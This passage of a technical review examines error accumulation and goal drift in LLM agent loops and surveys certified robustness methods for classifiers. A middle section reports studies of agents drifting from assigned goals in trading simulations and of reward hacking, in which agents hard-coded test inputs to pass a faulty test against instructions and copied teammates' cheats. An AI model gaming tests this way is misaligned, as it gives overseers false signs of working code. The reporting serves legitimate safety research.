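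The key assumption compares two runs that are identical up to some step and then receive different responses. Their distortion scores k steps after the last shared step may differ by at most

α(βB)^(k−2), for k ≥ 2,

where α is at most 1, B is the number of later queries that one response can directly influence, and βB is below 1. For a simple chain of calls, B = 1. With β = 0.7 and α = 1, the permitted difference falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49, and so on.

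The proof follows a forecast of the final total, updated after every step. One new response can change its own score by at most 1 and all later scores by at most 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 3.33, so it can move the forecast by at most 4.33. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of such bounded, unpredictable moves can wander. With a probability of at least 1 − η, the total distortion exceeds its average by less than

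(1 + α/(1 − βB)) · √(2T ln(1/η)).

The average itself grows in proportion to T. A sum of T numbers between 0 and 1 can never exceed T, however badly the agent behaves, so the exponential growth of errors that Fan and colleagues say their result rules out was already impossible. The substantive part of the theorem is the √T, which means that individual runs stay close to the average run.

The theorem doesn't apply when the effect of the first response never fades, and a run's total score can then be far from the average. Suppose an agent chooses between two customers with the same name at the first step, picks the wrong one half of the time, and never notices the mistake. Its later responses are then either all completely right or all completely wrong. The total is 0 in half of the runs and T in the other half, so every run is T/2 away from the average.

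If the assumption does hold, the theorem becomes informative only for long runs. In the experiments below, the average distortion was about 0.5 per step, so a run can't exceed the average by more than about T/2. For β = 0.7 and a confidence of 95%, the theorem compares with this trivial limit as follows:

| Tool calls | Theorem's limit on the excess | Trivial limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 5 |
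| 60 | 82 | 30 |
| 450 | 225 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 335 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,061 | 5,000 |

All of the experiments had 60 calls or fewer, where the theorem excludes nothing. The limits that Fan and colleagues plot alongside their data are much tighter because they multiply the variance by a smaller factor, 1 + 0.096 for 10 calls instead of the theorem's 1 + 17.8. The proof covers only the larger factor. An appendix justifies the smaller one by the assumed pattern of decay and reports that fewer than 7% of runs crossed the plotted limits in any setting. Even the tighter limit excludes little. For Qwen2-7B, it allowed a total of 9.15 out of a possible 10 after 10 calls, while the observed average was 5.26.

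Fan and colleagues also set β themselves, usually to 0.7. In their simulated chains, each new query depended on earlier ones with probability β, and the tools returned stored answers from a collection of 5,000 facts and a month of market data. When they estimated β from the correlations between distortion scores, they got values from 0.68 to 0.71. This estimate recovers the value they had set, but it doesn't measure how quickly errors fade in agents that write their own queries. A correlation is also an average, while the assumption has to hold for every pair of runs. The wrong-customer error could be rare enough to barely change the correlations.

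The choice of score affects measured distortion more than the choice of β does. Scoring only meaning, without checking exact facts, lowered distortion by about 80%, although the agents were no more reliable. Fan and colleagues explain that strict fact matching counts every paraphrase as an error. Raising β from 0.7 to 0.9 increased distortion per step by only about 4%.

They advise developers to make the assumption true by design. The agent should check its information against a trusted source about every nine steps, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04, and older context should influence it less than recent context. Regular checks could catch the wrong customer number. But reducing the influence of older context would also weaken the instruction, which is usually the oldest text, unless the program keeps it in place.

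### A restoring force fitted to conversations

Dongre and colleagues, who measured the KL divergence between a test model and GPT-4.1 on the same conversation, proposed a restoring force as well. In their model, the divergence D changes from turn to turn according to

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is a systematic change, ηₜ is noise of at most ε and δₜ is the effect of reminding the model of its goal. From this they obtain a bound on the distance to an equilibrium D*:

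|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The contraction factor λ, between 0 and 1, enters the proof as an assumption, as it does in *AOI*. Dongre and colleagues justify it by requiring g to be monotone, which isn't enough. If g(D) = 0.1D, the divergence grows by 10% per turn. The formula also breaks down for strong reminders. If δ̄ is larger than ε, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, and no distance can be smaller than a negative number. The paper itself calls the bound "illustrative rather than universal", and its main evidence is experimental.

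In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to keep to three bullet points, an academic tone and a set length while the user increasingly asked for a casual style. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated in both experiments but didn't keep growing. For the simulated customers, reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and the scores that another model gave for staying on goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

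Dongre and colleagues looked for a restoring force by fitting a line to the change in divergence, ΔD = a + bD. A negative slope b means high values tend to fall and low ones to rise. The next value is a + (1 + b)D, so each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b. This is a contraction only if b lies between −2 and 0.

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Factor 1 + b | Fitted equilibrium | R² |
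|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All the slopes are negative, which Dongre and colleagues take as evidence of a restoring force. But the slope for the 8B model with reminders is too negative for a contraction. Taken literally, it would make the divergence swing from one side of its equilibrium to the other and get 44% further away each time. The 70B model's fitted equilibrium rose with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

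Slopes near −1 would also appear if the divergence at each turn were independent noise around a fixed level, which is a simpler explanation than a "restoring force". Repeated rolls of a die show the same effect. After a 6, the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher. Fitting a line to the change from each roll to the next, against the current roll, gives a slope of exactly −1 and an R² of 0.5, even though the rolls are independent and no force pulls them back toward 3.5.

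There is too little data to tell the two explanations apart. All six rank correlations the paper reports for these fits are multiples of 1/28, as they would be with seven data points, so each fit probably uses the seven changes between eight turns. If so, a rough calculation from the R² values puts every slope within about 1.5 standard errors of −1.

Independent noise would still be good news in one respect, because it would mean the divergence didn't build up over eight turns. But the divergence compares two models that read the same conversation, so even if the conversation has gone off course, the divergence is zero when both models would continue it the same way. To find out whether an agent forgets a disturbance, researchers would have to copy a run, change something in one copy and let both continue.

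## Measured divergence and convergence in language model loops

Jaca and colleagues started copies of the same run from slightly different points and let them continue. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, and prompts that asked for long answers, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. To create the copies, they added random vectors with a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings. They chose this size to be distinguishable from rounding errors without changing the first token. The model always took the token with the highest logit, so random sampling could not make the copies diverge.

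### A delay and then a jump

In about 90% of the pairs, both copies produced identical text at first, and the distance between their hidden states (the vectors inside the model) sometimes shrank. Then, at some step, the copies produced different tokens. The distance jumped and soon leveled off.

To find out which parts of the model enlarge a disturbance, the researchers measured the Jacobian of each part separately:

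- Attention can stretch a disturbance in every layer. Its spectral norm grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. That is the worst-case rate that Castin and colleagues derived, and it is faster than the rate they measured in BERT.
- The feed-forward blocks can also stretch a disturbance in every layer. Even a disturbance in a random direction grew on average, except in the first few layers.
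- Normalization shrinks disturbances to large vectors, but the residual connections still carry the whole disturbance past it.

In the complete network, a disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Its size in the middle layers was proportional to its size at the start, so the network responded almost linearly. The layer measurements were similar for a second model, Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

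Another experiment limited how far back attention could reach. The copies never separated with a window of one token. They separated almost at once with other very short windows, never with medium windows, and after a delay with long windows.

The medium windows are a rare case where a short argument proves that a disturbance stops affecting the loop. If each of the 28 layers sees only the current token and the w − 1 before it, a disturbance in the prompt can directly affect the logits for at most 28(w − 1) further tokens. If both copies have written the same text until then, they will write the same text from then on. The user's instruction would stop affecting the loop in the same way.

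### Does this count as chaos?

Jaca and colleagues describe their results as signs of chaos. The usual test for chaos is the Lyapunov exponent λ, which describes how fast two nearby runs of a system separate:

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt).

Here d(t) is the distance after t steps. If λ = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 7 steps. A system is usually called chaotic if λ is positive and its runs stay within a bounded region without ever repeating.

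The researchers fitted this formula to their data, but the fit was generally poor. The estimated exponent was negative before the first differing token and turned positive at the jump, so the estimate depends on which steps the fit includes. They therefore give no robust value for λ and instead report the number of tokens until the texts first differ.

At temperature zero, a language model with a limited context window can't be chaotic in the strict sense, because it has finitely many possible contexts and must eventually return to one of them and repeat itself. But the repetition might never occur in practice, since a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096 allow about 10¹⁶⁰⁴² full contexts. Computer simulations of chaotic systems also have finitely many states, so finiteness is a weak objection to calling a model's behavior chaotic.

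The lack of exponential growth before the jump is a better reason for doubt. Near-ties between tokens could explain the delay without such growth. If the disturbance shifts the logits by about the same small amount at every step, the texts separate when the model reaches a step where the gap between the top two logits is smaller than that shift. Gaps that small become proportionally rarer as the shift shrinks, so a disturbance one tenth as large should take about ten times as long to change the text. In a chaotic system with λ = 0.1, the smaller disturbance would need only about 23 extra steps. Measuring the delay for several sizes of disturbance would help to tell the two explanations apart. The distances that shrank before the jump favor near-ties, as do the runs that separate because of rounding errors alone.

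Jaca and colleagues also found that last-layer hidden states return close to earlier positions for short stretches, as in the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection. But they trace some of these patterns to repeated phrases and changes of topic in the text.

The experiment shows that a tiny disturbance can lead to a completely different text. The researchers compared distances and did not grade the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the new text is worse.

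### Loops that settle down

Other loops move toward a narrow range of texts. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) started with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." Tacheny had an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 transform it 50 times at temperature 0.8, giving the model only the latest version each time. The experiment used two prompts, one to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning, and one to summarize the text and negate its main idea.

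Tacheny measured similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, and adjusted the scores to match human judgments.

| Prompt | Similarity to the previous sentence | Similarity to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.82 to 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Negate | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 | mostly below 0.2 |

Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt determines which kind occurs. This is plausible, but the published results come from one starting sentence and one run per prompt. "Contractive" here means only that a single run stays in a small region. In the theorems about forgetting, it has the stronger meaning that runs from different starting points converge.

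Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrasing on a larger scale in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. Their models paraphrased each of 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, again reading only the latest version. At each step the model produced 10 candidates, and the researchers kept the most probable one. They compared texts by Levenshtein distance, scaled from 0 to 1.

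The texts tended to alternate between two forms. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two steps earlier and subtracted the average distance from 1, so a score of 1 means every text is identical to the one two steps earlier. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A loop that hardly changed its text would also score highly, so the distance between neighboring texts matters too. With a prompt that required more varied grammar, a single paraphrase changed the text by about 0.68, but texts two steps apart differed by only 0.33. The model was therefore making large changes and then partly undoing them.

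Wang and colleagues explain the cycle by noting that if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. A is already in a style to which the model assigns high probability, so the model is likely to return A when asked to rewrite B. When they also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the texts settled into a cycle of three.

The two-step cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, alternated between four models or raised the temperature. When they edited 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The loop therefore corrected much of the disturbance, as a system with an attractor would. Choosing a candidate at random instead of the most probable one weakened the cycle, so the cycle comes partly from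 the selection rule.

The same score was 0.86 for polishing a text and 0.87 for translating it back and forth. The translation score is less informative because the task itself returns every second text to the original language.

### How the distance changes the finding

Tacheny's transcripts show that whether a loop appears to settle can depend on the choice of distance. Measured with the sentence encoder, the rewriting loop moved smoothly into a stable region. But its wording alternates from step 3 to step 12. Odd-numbered sentences describe music's power to "bridge cultural divides", and even-numbered ones describe its ability to "transcend cultural boundaries". Wang and colleagues found this kind of two-step cycle using Levenshtein distance. The encoder gives the two phrases similar vectors, so the cycle barely shows in distances between them.

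The negation loop also cycles. From step 21 to step 50, the sentences alternate between describing reality as fixed, objective or ordered (odd steps) and as fluid, subjective or chaotic (even steps). Tacheny's method found no clusters in this run because it requires consecutive sentences to be similar, and a loop that alternates between opposites never meets that condition. Comparing each sentence with the one two steps earlier might have revealed two clusters.

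Even for a single run, the number of clusters depends on how widely a cluster is allowed to spread. With different limits, Tacheny's method divided the rewriting loop into five clusters, two clusters or one.

Jaca and colleagues had the same problem with divergence. Some of their distances between hidden states jumped at the first differing token, while others rose gradually. The rise was also smoother when they compared whole sentences with an encoder. Three encoders gave similar results, which is reassuring, but all three average over many words, and that averaging may itself smooth the rise.

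Averaging a sentence into one vector can hide details an agent needs. By step 50 of Tacheny's rewriting loop, a sentence about music connecting people across "generations" had changed to say "time zones". A similar change to a delivery address or a file path could ruin a task while barely moving the sentence's vector.

### Drift away from a goal

Experiments on goal drift avoid this problem by scoring the agent's actions. In a trading simulation by Arike and colleagues, four models from 2024 managed a portfolio under pressure to abandon their goal. When the prompt only stated the goal, average drift after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

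In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it failed to sell a few of its old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

Arike and colleagues then examined whether the drift came from the context's length or its content. They replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and drift fell sharply in almost every case. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate the patterns in their context, although they call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, a bound that depends on the context only through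 its length leaves out the main cause of drift.

Imitation can also make an agent look more stable than it is. Menon and colleagues had newer models maximize profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instruction to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Both had held to their goal almost perfectly under pressure in the earlier test, so some of that steadiness may have come from copying their own past actions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

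Another way to measure drift is to record when an agent first fails. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trajectories with eight families of models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a delayed reward or take an immediate one, which ended the run. The researchers varied whether other agents could see the choice, what kind of stress the agent's assigned character was under, and how the agent deliberated.

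They analyzed the results with methods that medical researchers use to study patient survival. The central quantity is the hazard, the share of surviving runs that fail at a given step. If the hazard at step t is hₜ, then the share of runs that survive T steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

With a constant 2% chance of failure per step, for example, 67% of runs would survive 20 steps and about two in a billion would survive 1,000. But agents more often attributed early failures to impulse, and later ones to fatigue or a weighing of pros and cons. This suggests that the causes of failure change during a run, which makes it risky to extrapolate failure rates from the first 20 steps to step 1,000. The design also can't measure recovery, because a run ends at its first failure.

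### The effect of an agent's own history

In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, planting mistakes in a model's record made new mistakes more likely, except in models that reason before answering. In a related test, they measured how many steps of the sum a reasoning model could complete in a single answer with at least a 50% chance of making no mistakes. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If every step were equally reliable, the error rates would be about 0.03% and 0.16% per step.

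Newer models can still repeat bad behavior from their own history when that behavior is breaking a rule rather than making an arithmetic error. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that treats the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the test. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

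In one experiment, some agents saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" while working on a first problem, and others saw an empty record. The record was empty in both conditions for the second problem. When the same agent continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the conversation with notes thus reduced the difference from 38 percentage points to 7. A summary can produce this kind of forgetting, although different notes might have passed the cheat on.

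Agents also copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 cases when the record attributed the same cheat to a teammate.

### How cheating spreads between agents

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the unlabeled code that six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

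The difference of 0.42 can serve as a rough influence coefficient. If the only options are to cheat or not to cheat, it is the total variation distance between the two groups' choices. The Dobrushin coefficient of the two-state agent was the same kind of difference.

A similar theorem gives a condition under which a network of agents forgets its starting state. Let cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in agent j's last submission can shift agent i's probability of cheating, whatever the other neighbors did. We can pair the random draws of two copies of the network so that the chance that agent i differs between them is at most the sum, over its neighbors j, of cᵢⱼ times the chance that agent j differed in the round before. If the coefficients for each agent i add up to less than 1, the difference between the copies dies out. With six equally influential neighbors, each coefficient would have to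 be below 1/6, or about 0.17.

The measured 0.42 can't be used as cᵢⱼ, because it compares having at least one cheating neighbor with having none.

First, the neighbors may not account for all of the 0.42. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 live agents in a network, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first round can't have copied it directly. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Cheating also depended on the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second one. If the 2% figure includes those agents, it makes the neighbors' influence on the first problem look larger than it was.

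Second, influence depends on the model and on what else is in the context. In small teams, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 points, while the next two together added at most 10. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

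Warnings from honest agents reduced this influence. In teams where one member had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% cheated despite a warning. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The theorem requires the largest influence in any possible context, but 0.42 is only an average. In an earlier team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference of 0.90 is more than twice the 0.42 in the networks.

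### What a record without failures can rule out

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of 84 cases. If the cases were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the model cheats in at most 3.5% of such cases. But Vaid's experiments typically used 14 problems with six agents each. If agents tend to behave alike on the same problem, there are effectively only 14 independent cases, and the upper limit rises to 19%.

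These limits also apply only to contexts like the tested ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, which by the same calculation would put its rate below about 1.2%. But it did buy the wrong stocks when Arike and colleagues had it continue runs that GPT-4o mini had started. The drift was small on average, but there was no sign of it in the earlier runs.

Each of these experiments estimates an average tendency in the contexts that the researchers chose. The experiments can also give a lower bound on an agent's sensitivity. For example, at the prompts where Jaca and colleagues saw the texts separate, no valid certificate for the whole answer could have a radius above 0.0005. But none gives the upper bound that a worst-case guarantee needs.

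## Where certified robustness has worked

Worst-case guarantees exist for some image and text classifiers and for small control systems. In each case, people designed the system to make the proof possible and usually accepted more mistakes in return.

### Image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The product rule is exact for orthogonal matrices. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, so a stack of any number of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

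Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes some care. An ordinary update adds a small matrix to the weights, and the sum is rarely orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid this by training an unrestricted matrix V and computing the weights W from it:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the directions spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the column (1, 0), W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), and both have length 5. *LipNeXt* instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation at each update. Exact rotations are slow to compute, so the method approximates them. After each pass through the training data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

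Errors in such approximations can invalidate a certificate, because a layer's true Lipschitz constant may then be above 1. Lai and colleagues warn that these errors can leave layers not quite orthogonal in two earlier designs, SOC and LOT.

The choice of activation function also matters. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases the differences between negative numbers by turning them all into zero. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are off and a disturbance is spread evenly over the neurons. Each layer then removes half of the disturbance's squared length, and after 32 layers only 1/65,536 of the original length is left. The bound of 1 would still be valid but far too high, and the logits would respond so weakly to the image that margins would be tiny. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The slope is then always 1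 or −1, so a small enough disturbance passes through the whole stack at its original size, and the bound of 1 for these layers is exact. The network can still learn to remove larger differences, because 3 and −3 have the same absolute value.

Orthogonal matrices mix the entries of the vector at one position in the image, but a classifier also has to combine neighboring positions. Most image models do this with convolution filters, which replace each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. *LipNeXt* proves that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a filter on a single channel (one entry of the vector, taken across the whole image) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the channel and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts. Each block moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth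 in each of four directions. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The blocks also have no residual connections, so they avoid the doubling that inflates a transformer's bound.

Shifts replace attention here, but they would be a poor substitute for it in an agent. If each of 32 layers moves information by one position, the information can travel at most 32 positions, and an agent's instruction may be 100,000 tokens back.

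For images, the exchange pays off. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShift*, replaced the attention in a vision transformer with shifts and compared the result with an earlier transformer that used L2 attention, the version with a finite Lipschitz constant. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, the two models had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 36.2% and 36.3%. At a radius of 36/255, the certified accuracy was 28.1% with shifts and 2.3% with L2 attention. (The figure for shifts may be somewhat too high, because the paper scales down the computed constant to allow for dropout, a training technique, and describes this as an empirical correction.)

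### Results on ImageNet

Lipschitz classifiers long did poorly on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories. LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has up to 2 billion weights. The table compares it with two earlier designs, LiResNet and Lai and colleagues' BRONet. "Clean" accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Each radius has a separate model trained for it.

| Model | Weights | Clean, radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
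|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, BRONet came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy with about a twentieth of the weights, although it used extra training images produced by another model. LipNeXt's lead is clearer at radius 1. In tests on 400 of the categories, its certified accuracy at that radius rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as the layers became four times as wide, with no sign of leveling off. Adding more layers stopped helping at about 64.

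All of these models are much less accurate than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which label more than 80% of the images correctly. Lai and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks, which they prove makes large margins on the training data harder to achieve. Their training method therefore stops rewarding increases in an image's margin once it is large, so that the network can use its capacity for other images.

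### What the radii mean for a picture

In these calculations, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and distance is the straight-line distance between two images over all their numbers. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Each is normally stored as one of 256 levels, so the smallest change to one number is 1/255.

A radius of 36/255 allows one color value to change by 36 levels, or 1,296 color values to change by one level each. Spread evenly over the whole image, the change is less than a tenth of a level per color value. A radius of 1 allows one color value of one pixel to go from its minimum to its maximum, or 65,025 color values to change by one level each. Turning one black pixel white exceeds that radius, because all three of its color values change and the distance is √3 ≈ 1.73. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range is a distance of about 3.9.

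The certificates therefore cover mostly invisible changes, plus some conspicuous changes to a few pixels. They don't cover a different camera angle or a sticker on a road sign. But invisible changes were the original problem with image classifiers, and a guarantee against them is useful because they should never alter the right label.

### Randomized smoothing

The other successful method leaves the network as it is and puts a vote around it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, describe the procedure:

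1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies. The class with the most votes is the answer of the "smoothed" classifier.
3. From the share of votes, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class. The limit should hold with high confidence, such as 99.9%.
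4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here a share p of the area under a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "dog". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability that a noisy copy gets that label is at least about 98.65%. Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is about 2.21, so the radius is about 0.5 × 2.21, or 1.1. The majority vote will be "dog" for every image within that distance of the original.

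The formula comes from the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the changed version. For a given p, the classifier that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. In this worst case, a share p of the first cloud lies on the "dog" side, so the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's center, and "dog" keeps its majority until the center crosses it.

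The same argument shows that Φ⁻¹ of the true vote probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the network is. This would hold even for a network with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. The noise is also far larger than the disturbance it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically moves a 224 × 224 image a distance of 194, while the certified radius in the example is 1.1.

Most classifiers are not accurate under that much noise. If the votes scatter, p falls below one half and there is no certificate. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply for networks trained without noise. Developers can train the classifier on noisy images, or pass each noisy copy through a denoiser before classifying it. The proof still holds with a denoiser, because the theorem applies to the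 denoiser and classifier together as one function.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reported the highest ImageNet figures among methods that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser. Such denoisers sometimes guess the noise wrongly and produce a distorted picture. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that leads to especially misleading pictures and train the classifier on those. They compare three versions of the method, the first two from earlier work by Carlini and colleagues:

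| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 13% |
| Trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Trained on the most misleading denoised images | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 38% | 29% |

The columns give certified accuracy at each radius. The test used only 100 images, so a figure such as 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Smoothing still has clearly higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, which reached 22.4% at radius 1. The system's classifier is BEiT-v2, a vision transformer with ordinary attention, so smoothing can work with attention. However, the certificate covers the majority vote, not the transformer alone.

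A certified answer can still be wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) smoothed a different ImageNet classifier and certified its answer for 70% of images at a radius of 0.14. The certified answer was correct for 56% of all images and wrong for 14%, where the certificate guaranteed that the wrong label would not change within that radius.

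### The cost of the vote

Cohen and colleagues ran their network up to 100,000 times to certify each image, whereas LipNeXt needs only one run. The 100,000 runs took about 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test set this way would take more than 1,500 hours.

More samples mainly help certify larger radii. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote, 10,000 samples give a radius of at most 1.6, and 100,000 samples raise that limit only to 1.9.

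Each certificate also has a small chance of being invalid. At 99.9% confidence per certificate, the chance that a rollout with 1,000 certified decisions contains at least one invalid certificate could be as high as 63%, if the errors are independent. But reducing the chance of error a hundredfold, to 0.001% per decision, lowers the maximum radius for 10,000 samples only from 1.6 to 1.5. The number of passes is a bigger problem for an agent. If it writes 100 tokens at each of 1,000 steps and every token needs 10,000 passes, one rollout takes a billion passes.

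Several groups have tried to avoid most of this computation. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from a single pass. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images and find a safety correction large enough for nearly all of them. On image benchmarks, the certified accuracy was within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing, and the method saves enough computation to make up for its training after about 100,000 images. Zargarbashi and colleagues also calibrate a test that takes little compute, which reduces the total from 2,000 passes to 51, most of them used to choose the label.

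The test that saves computation gives a weaker guarantee. It makes a false approval when it approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. In the main experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the guarantee allows false approvals for up to 5% of all inputs, averaged over images like those used for calibration. If an attacker can change the label for only 5% of inputs, the test could approve all of them and still meet the guarantee. The average also means little if an attacker can choose which images to start from, or if an agent's own actions take it into situations unlike the calibration set.

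Lin and colleagues instead approximate the network near the image by a linear function and calculate the effect of the noise from its slope. Their derivation requires the noise to be small. For a 224 by 224 image and σ = 0.5, the linear approximation would have to hold over a distance of about 194, and the method does not check that it does. The resulting radius is therefore better read as an estimate than as the formal guarantee they describe.

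### Text classifiers and the counting of edits

For text, a natural guarantee is that a classifier's prediction will stay the same if the input is changed by up to a given number of edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, the method for convolutional text classifiers mentioned in the first section. These classifiers read text one character at a time.

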